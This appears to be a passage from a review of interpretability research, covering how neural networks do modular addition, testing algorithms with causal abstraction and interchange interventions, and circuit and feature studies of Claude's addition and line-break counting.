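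Squaring works because, as with the midbrain neurons of *Gymnarchus*, the square of a sum contains the product of its terms. Each unit's output also contains unwanted terms that depend on its shift φ. The shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so these terms cancel when the network adds up the outputs. With squaring, each frequency is left with a score of

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

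This is the pizza's score with a square in place of the absolute value. When the network adds up all the frequencies, the extra factor produces smaller false peaks at a + a and b + b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer scores 1.25. The candidates 3 (5 + 5) and 1 (4 + 4) each score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5.

Adding up the scores across frequencies also makes a pizza harder to recognise. In the table of pairs, each row of pizza scores adds up to about 1.75, except the row for 1 and 1. The total barely depends on the difference between the inputs, although the score at each frequency does. A network that uses many frequencies could therefore have a high distance irrelevance without being a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks that add modulo 31, but those values alone do not show that the networks add angles before reaching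 the units.

This does not explain why Zhong and colleagues' two networks still behaved differently even when tested one circle at a time. Most likely, both networks start from midpoints, but later steps remove more of the dependence on the difference in one network than in the other. The disc is strong evidence against attention adding the angles, but weaker evidence that the networks do everything else in the same way.

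Most of what Nanda and colleagues concluded still holds. They measured the units' activations after f was applied, when the products are already present, so their evidence that the network computes the sine and cosine of the total does not depend on where in the network the multiplication happens.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

Earlier in 2025, much the same group had proposed a more general description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They argued that clock and pizza networks, as well as networks without attention, all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

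The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets one replace a calculation with a large modulus by several calculations with smaller moduli. Since 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number in this range that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. To add modulo 91, one can add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then find the one number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

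A wave whose frequency divides the modulus can pick out numbers with the same remainder. Modulo 66, for example, a wave with frequency 11 has the same value at all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 6. These numbers form a coset. A prime modulus has no useful divisors, but a wave still gives some candidates higher scores than others, and McCracken and colleagues call these higher-scoring groups approximate cosets. In the table for 5 + 4, 2 is the only candidate in all three groups. The scores are positive for 1, 2 and 3 when k = 1, for 2, 5 and 6 when k = 2, and for 0, 2 and 4 when k = 3.

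McCracken and colleagues also worked out how many frequencies a network needs if they are random and equally weighted. By their formula, four frequencies with a modulus of 113 give at least an even chance that the correct answer will lead every other by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. With a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and so did the number their trained networks used. Single-layer networks without trained embeddings are an exception and use all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

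### What the networks have in common

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues call the networks' common solution "computational-level" in Marr's sense, though they say they did not formally use Marr's levels in their main analysis. The label does not fit well. At Marr's computational level, the networks share the problem of adding modulo p, but a network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would share it too. The approximate theorem excludes the memorising network by specifying a representation (waves at several frequencies) and a way of using it (adding up scores until one candidate stands out), both of which belong to the algorithmic level.

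Elsewhere in the paper they call it an abstract algorithm, meaning a template that different procedures can fill in. This is more accurate, but the template does not specify how a network combines the wave for a with the wave for b, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. The claim that *Eigenmannia* and *Gymnarchus* share an algorithm had the same problem.

The template is also hard to refute once researchers have found waves in a network. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit that follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Most of the evidence for their account is therefore evidence that the waves exist. Nanda and colleagues had already found the waves in one kind of network, and McCracken and colleagues show that they occur across many designs, depths and moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular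 Arithmetic* (2026) extends this finding to an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is weaker when the modulus is prime. In the exact theorem, each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but with a prime modulus a single frequency already gives the correct answer the highest score, and further frequencies only increase its lead. McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus allowed it. They broadened the idea after finding that networks often used only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that did not. The best evidence for a connection with remainders is that their networks preferred frequencies that divide 66 when adding modulo 66, which does not follow from the use of waves alone.

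The networks thus seem to share the outline of an algorithm. Whether they also share its details depends on what happens between the midpoints and the logits.

### A known task with every part visible

Researchers could not settle how *Eigenmannia* combines amplitude with timing partly because nobody had seen the synapses involved. In these networks every measurement is available, and the disagreement is about which measurements to compare and how coarsely to describe them. The clock and pizza networks look the same when compared by the signals entering their units, but different when compared by their logits for a single circle.

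The result can also depend on how researchers order the numbers. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a different algorithm that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain if one lists the numbers as successive powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰. To multiply 5 by 4, one can write them as 3⁵ and 3⁴ and add the exponents modulo 6, because the powers repeat after six steps. This gives 3³, or 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. In this order the network's waves are as simple as those for addition. Earlier researchers had all the weights of such networks, but looked for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers.

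Even a complete account of the algorithm would not explain why training produces it, a distinction that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) emphasises. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, frequencies compete within each unit during training, and the winner is usually one that started out strong and well aligned. The frequencies a network uses therefore depend largely on its random starting weights.

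The remaining dispute about the clock and pizza procedures should be easier to settle than the one about the fish. Researchers could keep a single frequency in each of the two published networks and measure how strongly the signal depends on the difference between the inputs at every step from the units to the logits. If the dependence disappears in one network but persists in the other, the two procedures differ at that step.

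## Testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm

Researchers studying modular addition found waves inside their networks, then disagreed about which algorithm the waves were part of. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether values inside the network behave like its variables. The standard for success is causal abstraction, a formal relation in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm.

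### Swapping values between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. It might add the first two and then the third, so the proposed algorithm is

s = a + b

output = s + c

The researcher next guesses which part of the network holds s, and usually has to try many locations. The test for each location is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value during one run with its value from a run on another input. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 6:

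1. Run the algorithm on the source input, which makes s equal to 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set s to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on the source input and record the activations at the chosen location.
4. Run the network on the base input, overwrite that location with the recorded activations, and let the later layers continue as usual.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

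If later layers ignore the location, the output will still be 6. If the location already holds the total of all three numbers, the output will be 15.

One pair of inputs is not enough to show that a location holds a + b. With a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6, replacing any two base numbers with their source values raises the total by 6, to 12. A location that held b + c or a + c would therefore give the same output. A source input of 4, 6, 9 separates the three possibilities, giving 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and the match is exact only if every pair gives the predicted output. The location of c has to pass the same test.

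The general requirement is

τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm. Interchange interventions test only values that some input actually produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore treats a definition based on them as weaker than one that lets the experimenter set a variable to any value.

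### Scoring the match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how often the match holds:

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs where the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's / all pairs tested

The score needs a baseline because swapping a location that has no effect can still give the predicted answer. In the addition example, this happens when the two inputs have the same a + b, which is true of about 7% of pairs. When the answer is only yes or no, it can happen about half the time. To avoid this problem, Geiger and colleagues required some swaps that should change the answer.

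Sampling also limits what a score can show. If 1,000 random pairs all pass, up to about 0.3% of all pairs could plausibly fail, or 3,000 of the million pairs in the addition example. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports a proposed match on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that the score also does not show where the failures are. A score of 81% could come from scattered failures, or from swaps that fail whenever a is 0 in either input and succeed otherwise.

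Even so, passing the test is much stronger evidence than finding that a variable can be decoded. Researchers decode variables with a probe, a simple model trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that hold a + b, a + b + c, and c, in which only the a + b + c unit affects the output. Swapping the value of the a + b unit doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't use that value, even though a probe can read it perfectly.

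Their main experiment showed the same difference on a larger scale. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 88% of the time on difficult new examples. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. Using probes, they could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few.

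For each variable, they tested a million ordered pairs drawn from 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed. BERT had a substantial set for almost every variable. The sets were much smaller for an older type of network that was right only 46% of the time. But the sets could differ between variables, so the result does not show that BERT carries out the whole algorithm on any one group of sentences.

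### How a swap differs from a lesion or stimulation

A lesion tests whether an animal loses an ability, but many accounts of what the destroyed cells compute may predict the same loss, as with the lesions in *Eigenmannia*. An interchange intervention instead tests for a particular wrong answer, and few accounts of the addition network predict that it will answer 12 when given 1, 2 and 3.

Stimulation may cause activity unlike anything the animal's brain normally produces. Applying glutamate to a nucleus, for example, excites many cells at once. A swap takes its replacement values from the network's own normal activity, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

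To do the same in a fish, an experimenter would have to record every cell in a nucleus while the fish met a neighbour with a higher frequency, then reproduce that activity in each cell while the fish met one with a lower frequency. The closest of the insect studies used a laser to move the goal signal in a fly's FC2 cells, but it did not reproduce a recorded pattern.

An experimenter can also run a network twice on the same input, with and without a change, and be sure that nothing else differs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise that measurements in networks are exact and experiments perfectly repeatable. An animal is never in quite the same state twice, so biologists have to average over trials and animals. Damaging or stimulating tissue may also affect the tissue around it.

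### Checking the method on networks with a known algorithm

One way to check a test is to apply it where the answer is known. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It receives two pairs of items and must say whether they show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or if neither does. With each item represented by 0 or 1, and with f turning negative numbers into zero, the first layer is

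h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = f(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = f(x₄ − x₃)

The first pair matches if h₁ and h₂ are both zero, and the second matches if h₃ and h₄ are both zero. Later units compare the pairs.

For inputs of 0 and 1, an algorithm that compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two comparisons agree, always gives the same answers. No experiment on these inputs and their outputs alone could distinguish the two algorithms, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose the base input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source input is 1, 1, 1, 0. The correct answer for both is "no". Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source makes the network treat the first pair as matching. The second pair already matches, so the network answers "yes", as predicted by the algorithm it was built to follow. If h₁ and h₂ instead held the comparison between the first and third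 items, the answer would stay "no".

The experimenter has to swap both units together. Copying h₁ alone can make h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, which no input produces.

Trained networks usually don't keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for this task found no separate groups of units for the two comparisons. The comparisons appeared only after a rotation, which describes the same activations along new axes.

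The addition example shows why this can help. Suppose a network stores s = a + b and c in two units as mixtures:

u = 0.8s − 0.6c

v = 0.6s + 0.8c

output = 0.2u + 1.4v

For the base input 1, 2, 3, u is 0.6, v is 4.2, and the output is 6. For the source input 4, 5, 6, u is 3.6 and v is 10.2. Swapping u alone gives 6.6 and swapping v alone gives 14.4, so neither unit alone encodes s. But s equals 0.8u + 0.6v, and c equals 0.8v − 0.6u. Setting s to 9 while keeping c at 3 changes u to 5.4 and v to 7.8, which gives an output of 12.

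Researchers can search for such a rotation automatically with distributed alignment search. It adjusts the axes in small steps so that the network's outputs after swaps agree more closely with the algorithm's. The network's weights do not change.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the reverse approach of training the network itself until swaps have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. This produces networks with a known structure, but a high score on the same kind of swap then partly measures how well the training worked. A hand-built network is a more independent check, although its tidy layout makes the variables easier to find.

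### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A test that accepts the right algorithm can also accept others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

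Many sequences of logical steps compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

| Search | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret its units | The circuit computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and each unit's activations fit a logical step | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each |
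| Choose an algorithm, then find its variables | Interchange intervention accuracy is 100% | 159 mappings, including some for each of the two algorithms tested |

In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations of one network.

They repeated the searches on networks with hidden layers of two to five units, trained on various logical functions. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

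The counts overstate the number of algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. If two units carry the same value, the algorithm may pass the test in both places. The circuit test can also accept a part of the network that computes XOR on its own but may contribute little when the rest is present. But Méloux and colleagues found perfect mappings for both of the algorithms they tested with swaps, so duplicate locations do not account for all the explanations they counted.

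XOR may also be an unusually hard case for telling algorithms apart, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from small random noise, and competing algorithms have few chances to make different predictions. Moore and Anderson showed that behaviour alone may not identify a single mechanism or representation, and in this case even complete access to the inside of the network is not enough to identify one.

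In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. This suggests that more realistic data will not necessarily remove the problem, although it does not show how many algorithms the whole network could be said to follow.

Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

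### Mappings that do the computing themselves

Rotations are a restricted kind of mapping, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require such a restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They allowed any reversible mapping of each layer's activations, however complicated, and considered interchange interventions only. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

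1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activations identify the input, a mapping can in effect recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The match is then perfect even though the mapping, rather than the network, performs the algorithm's computation.

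The hand-built network for comparing pairs does not meet the second assumption. Its first layer responds identically when the first pair is 0, 0 and when it is 1, 1, so no mapping can recover from that layer whether the first item equals the third. When a network discards information, researchers can therefore rule out some algorithms under any mapping. However, Sutter and colleagues think the assumption is usually reasonable, and they prove that it almost always holds for transformers with random weights if activations have unlimited precision.

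They also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, starting with a network trained to compare two pairs, which was right more than 99% of the time. Rotations recovered the comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear mappings, which were small neural networks, recovered them almost perfectly in all three layers. The most complex mapping scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

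The other task used sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", which the network should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. Non-linear mappings scored 100% on untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

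The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the mapping. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network for comparing pairs stores its first item and does everything else in one later step, but even non-linear mappings scored only about 50%. They attribute this to the mappings' limited capacity, since the activations did seem to contain the item's identity.

### Restricting the mapping and testing new inputs

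The most common response is to allow only linear mappings such as rotations. Units in the next layer start by taking weighted sums, so the network can easily use a variable that a weighted sum can recover. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), for example, uses this restriction. In the experiment with names, the score for linear mappings roughly followed the largest model's own improvement during training, while the most complex non-linear mapping scored close to 100% throughout.

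However, a linear search can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols this way, although they knew of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text.

Linear mappings can also make a network appear to implement steps it does not compute. Suppose a layer contains only copies of a, b and c, and the output adds all three in one step. A rotation and a change of scale turn the first two values into their sum, a + b, and difference, b − a. For the base input 1, 2, 3, the sum is 3 and the difference is 1. If we replace the sum with 9, taken from the source input 4, 5, 6, and keep the difference, the first two values become 4 and 5 and the output becomes 12, as (a + b) + c predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so this algorithm scores 100%. A different rotation gives a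 + (b + c) the same score. Neither order of addition describes the network better than the other, because the network adds all three numbers at once.

Another response is to prefer simple accounts and penalise complicated mappings. Researchers who use probes have long faced the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network does not perform. They have tried limiting the probe's capacity and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but have not agreed on the right balance. A useful control is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the score is just as high, the algorithm probably came from the mapping.

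Testing on new inputs makes it harder for a mapping to succeed by memorising. When Sutter and colleagues found a mapping using one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Their earlier mappings had succeeded even on examples held back from training, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the proposed algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still consider causal abstraction a suitable definition of implementing an algorithm. But they argue that an algorithm a network implements in this minimal sense may not explain its behaviour. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, which is more likely if the mapping reflects how the network works. They cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict how language models would handle altered versions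 of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers should apply the same procedure whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

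## What has been recovered from large language models

Researchers can check a network trained only on modular addition on every possible input. They cannot do this for a large language model, which answers questions, translates and writes programs with a single set of weights and might receive more texts than anyone could list. They still study it much as they study animals. Some vary the input text and examine the output, while others trace the activations in between.

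### Predictions from the training task

GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters fits the prediction that a model trained on text does better when the right answer is a common piece of text. In another test that Ku and colleagues describe, GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. A person who replaced each letter by rule would do equally well on both.

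Such a gap could arise if the model weighs how well each candidate answer fits the coded message against how common it is in ordinary text. Suppose the right answer fits the message 20 times better than a wrong one. If both are equally common, the model favours the right answer by 20 to 1. If the wrong one is 100 times more common, the model favours it by 5 to 1. A model that applied the cipher perfectly would rule out the wrong answer however common it was.

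Both tests used GPT-4, so the percentages can't be applied to current models, many of which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing out these steps should strengthen the evidence for the right answer and shrink the gap. The argument predicts only the direction of the gap, so a small gap in a new model would not refute it. A test of a current model would have to compare common and rare answers on a task the model still sometimes gets wrong.

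Behaviour can also show where a model departs from an ideal. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should be zero. If a model gives these probabilities as 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the result is −0.1, so its judgements are inconsistent. Ku and colleagues reported that GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent in much the same way as people's. This similarity is a reason to look for a common cause, but different procedures could easily produce the same bias.

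In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend this kind of work as behavioural science. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for wording that gets better results, from prompt science, which varies the wording to discover and confirm regularities in a model's behaviour. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding it. Both directions use the same rule, so a model that had simply learned the rule should have managed both. Holtzman and Tan also complain that interpretability research has largely confirmed hypotheses people already had, whereas prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for.

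### A substitute that people can read

Their complaint fits some of the work on language models, but not the best-known result on addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Most units in such a model respond to several unrelated things, so a single unit's activation is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore traced the computation in a more readable substitute, called a replacement model, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. It works as follows:

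1. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's ordinary units compute (everything except attention). This network has 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
2. For the prompt under study, copy the original model's attention pattern and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
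3. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output, discard the weak connections, and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. Change those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the simplified diagram predicts.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that they changed selected features instead of copying everything at one location. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step procedure was only part of the explanation.

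The substitute model contains correction terms that nobody can interpret, and because its attention pattern is copied from the original, the diagram can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

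### Adding without carrying

To find out what the features for addition represent, the researchers gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 prompts. For 36 + 59 they found two paths that run in parallel:

| Path | What its features respond to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The total is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The total ends in 5 |

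The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In this idealised version, the answer is right as long as the rough path comes within 5 of the true total. The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and neither path passes a carry to the other.

This procedure might not be identifiable from its errors. If the rough estimate is too far off, the answer is wrong by ten but has the correct last digit, which also happens when someone forgets to carry. However, forgetting to carry only affects sums that need a carry and always makes the answer too small, while a bad estimate could make the answer to any sum too large or too small.

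The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model had to predict the year of publication next. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, because the change produced a particular wrong answer in a setting unlike the sums that had suggested its role.

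The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step without outputting it. To complete (4 + 5) * 3 correctly, it has to multiply 9 by 3 to get 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but features that detected the type of expression led it to use the 9 in the multiplication.

### What the model writes about its own method

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation of 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

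This is one example, and a carrying procedure could exist in the part of the computation that the substitute misses. But the features that were found account for the answer without one. A psychologist who asked the model how it adds would have recorded the wrong algorithm, and the model's correct totals would have seemed to confirm that algorithm.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the model's account of addition with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they did not get the option they picked.

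### Waves or a table

Other researchers have explained addition in language models differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models represent numbers with waves and combine them by the clock procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models use a collection of simple heuristics, each of which recognises a pattern in the numbers and favours answers that fit it. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like heuristics.

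These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because waves can carry the same information as the two paths. Suppose a model gives each candidate answer c for 36 + 59 the score

cos(2π(95 − c)/10) + cos(2π(95 − c)/100)

The first wave repeats every 10 numbers and the second every 100:

| Candidate | Wave of period 10 | Wave of period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
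| 85 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The fast wave distinguishes totals by their last digit, and the slow wave by their size. A unit that responded only when the fast wave was above 0.9 would look like a detector for totals ending in 5. One researcher could therefore find a wave in the same activations where another finds a heuristic.

The accounts disagree about how the model gets from the two numbers to the total. A table needs a separate entry for each pair of last digits, while rotation handles every pair with the same operation. Removing the entry for 6 + 9 should therefore leave 2 + 3 intact, whereas disrupting the rotation should affect both. The experiment with the journal favours a table, at least in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a method that breaks activity into separate features tends to make a continuous process look like a table, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic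 keeps Claude's weights private and the other two teams studied other models, so the disagreement may also reflect differences between the models.

### Counting characters to break a line

Researchers have described one computation, the prediction of line breaks, both as separate features and as a continuous curve. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width, as in old emails and court rulings. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only code numbers for words and parts of words. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, an eight-letter word won't fit, because it also needs a space.

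Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width. The replacement-model method suggested a procedure with three steps:

1. Add up the lengths of the words to get the number of characters in the current line, and estimate the width limit from earlier lines.
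2. Compare the two to estimate how many characters remain.
3. Compare what remains with the length of the likely next word, and break the line if the word won't fit.

Ten features represent the current character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features with place cells, neurons in mice and other mammals that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. The widening ranges also resemble how animals perceive number, which is less precisely for larger quantities.

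The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features mark points along this curve. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between giving every count its own direction, which would use too much of the model's capacity, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, and that result alone could have led researchers to conclude that the model stores the count as a single quantity along a straight line.

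The curve makes the comparison in the second step easier to understand. Simplify it to a circle, with the count n and the limit w as angles. An attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between words) can rotate one angle by a fixed offset d before comparing it with the other, which gives the score

cos(2π(w − n − d)/P)

where P is the number of characters in a full turn. The score is highest when exactly d characters remain. With P = 200 and d = 8, it is 1 when 8 characters remain but still 0.93 when 20 remain, so one such head is a poor judge of distance. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate. It then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. If one plots the two as the axes of a graph, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

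Gurnee and colleagues tested the model's character count by removing the dimensions that represent it from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next but changed little elsewhere, which suggests that these dimensions are specific to the task. In a more precise test, they took a line with 42 characters and replaced the component representing its count with the average value for other counts. Changing only the count's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also constructed "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the attention heads and so interfere with the model's tracking of position.

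Before using features, the same researchers had tried probes and replacements and made little progress. They later realised that they had been looking for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. As with the microprocessor, full access was of little use until they knew which variables to look for. An automatic search for features supplied those variables, which answers part of Holtzman and Tan's complaint, although people still had to recognise what the features meant.

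Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude, so work on public models is a useful check. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, used the same set-up on models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it breaks lines. They also found that some automatically generated descriptions of features were wrong, which is a risk for any method that relies on such labels.

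### A hypothesis from cognitive science

The model that counts characters can also answer questions about the length of a line. In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic asked whether it does both in the same way, as part of a larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took their hypothesis from the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel and without awareness, but a small selection of information enters a shared workspace. Many processes can read this information, which makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

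To look for something similar in a language model, the researchers needed a way to find information that the model could put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations h at a given layer affects the activations at the last layer, for the current word and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Multiplying h by J, and then by the model's output weights, scores every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. They call the part of the activations made up of a few word directions the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

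Researchers tested the role of word directions in the model by swapping one for another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the text never mentions it. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

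The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They estimated the full representation of each middle step by a different method, split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped each part separately:

| Part swapped | Questions with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 28% |
| Outside, with the J-space held constant | 6% |

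The part outside the J-space contained most of the variation but had much less effect, and nearly all of that effect depended on the J-space itself. Probes alone would not have revealed this.

The line-break experiment shows the limits of the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of fixed width. When the model only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model seems to use the count in one way to break lines and in another to answer questions about it. This could explain how a model can add by one procedure and describe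 another, although the researchers did not test that with 36 + 59.

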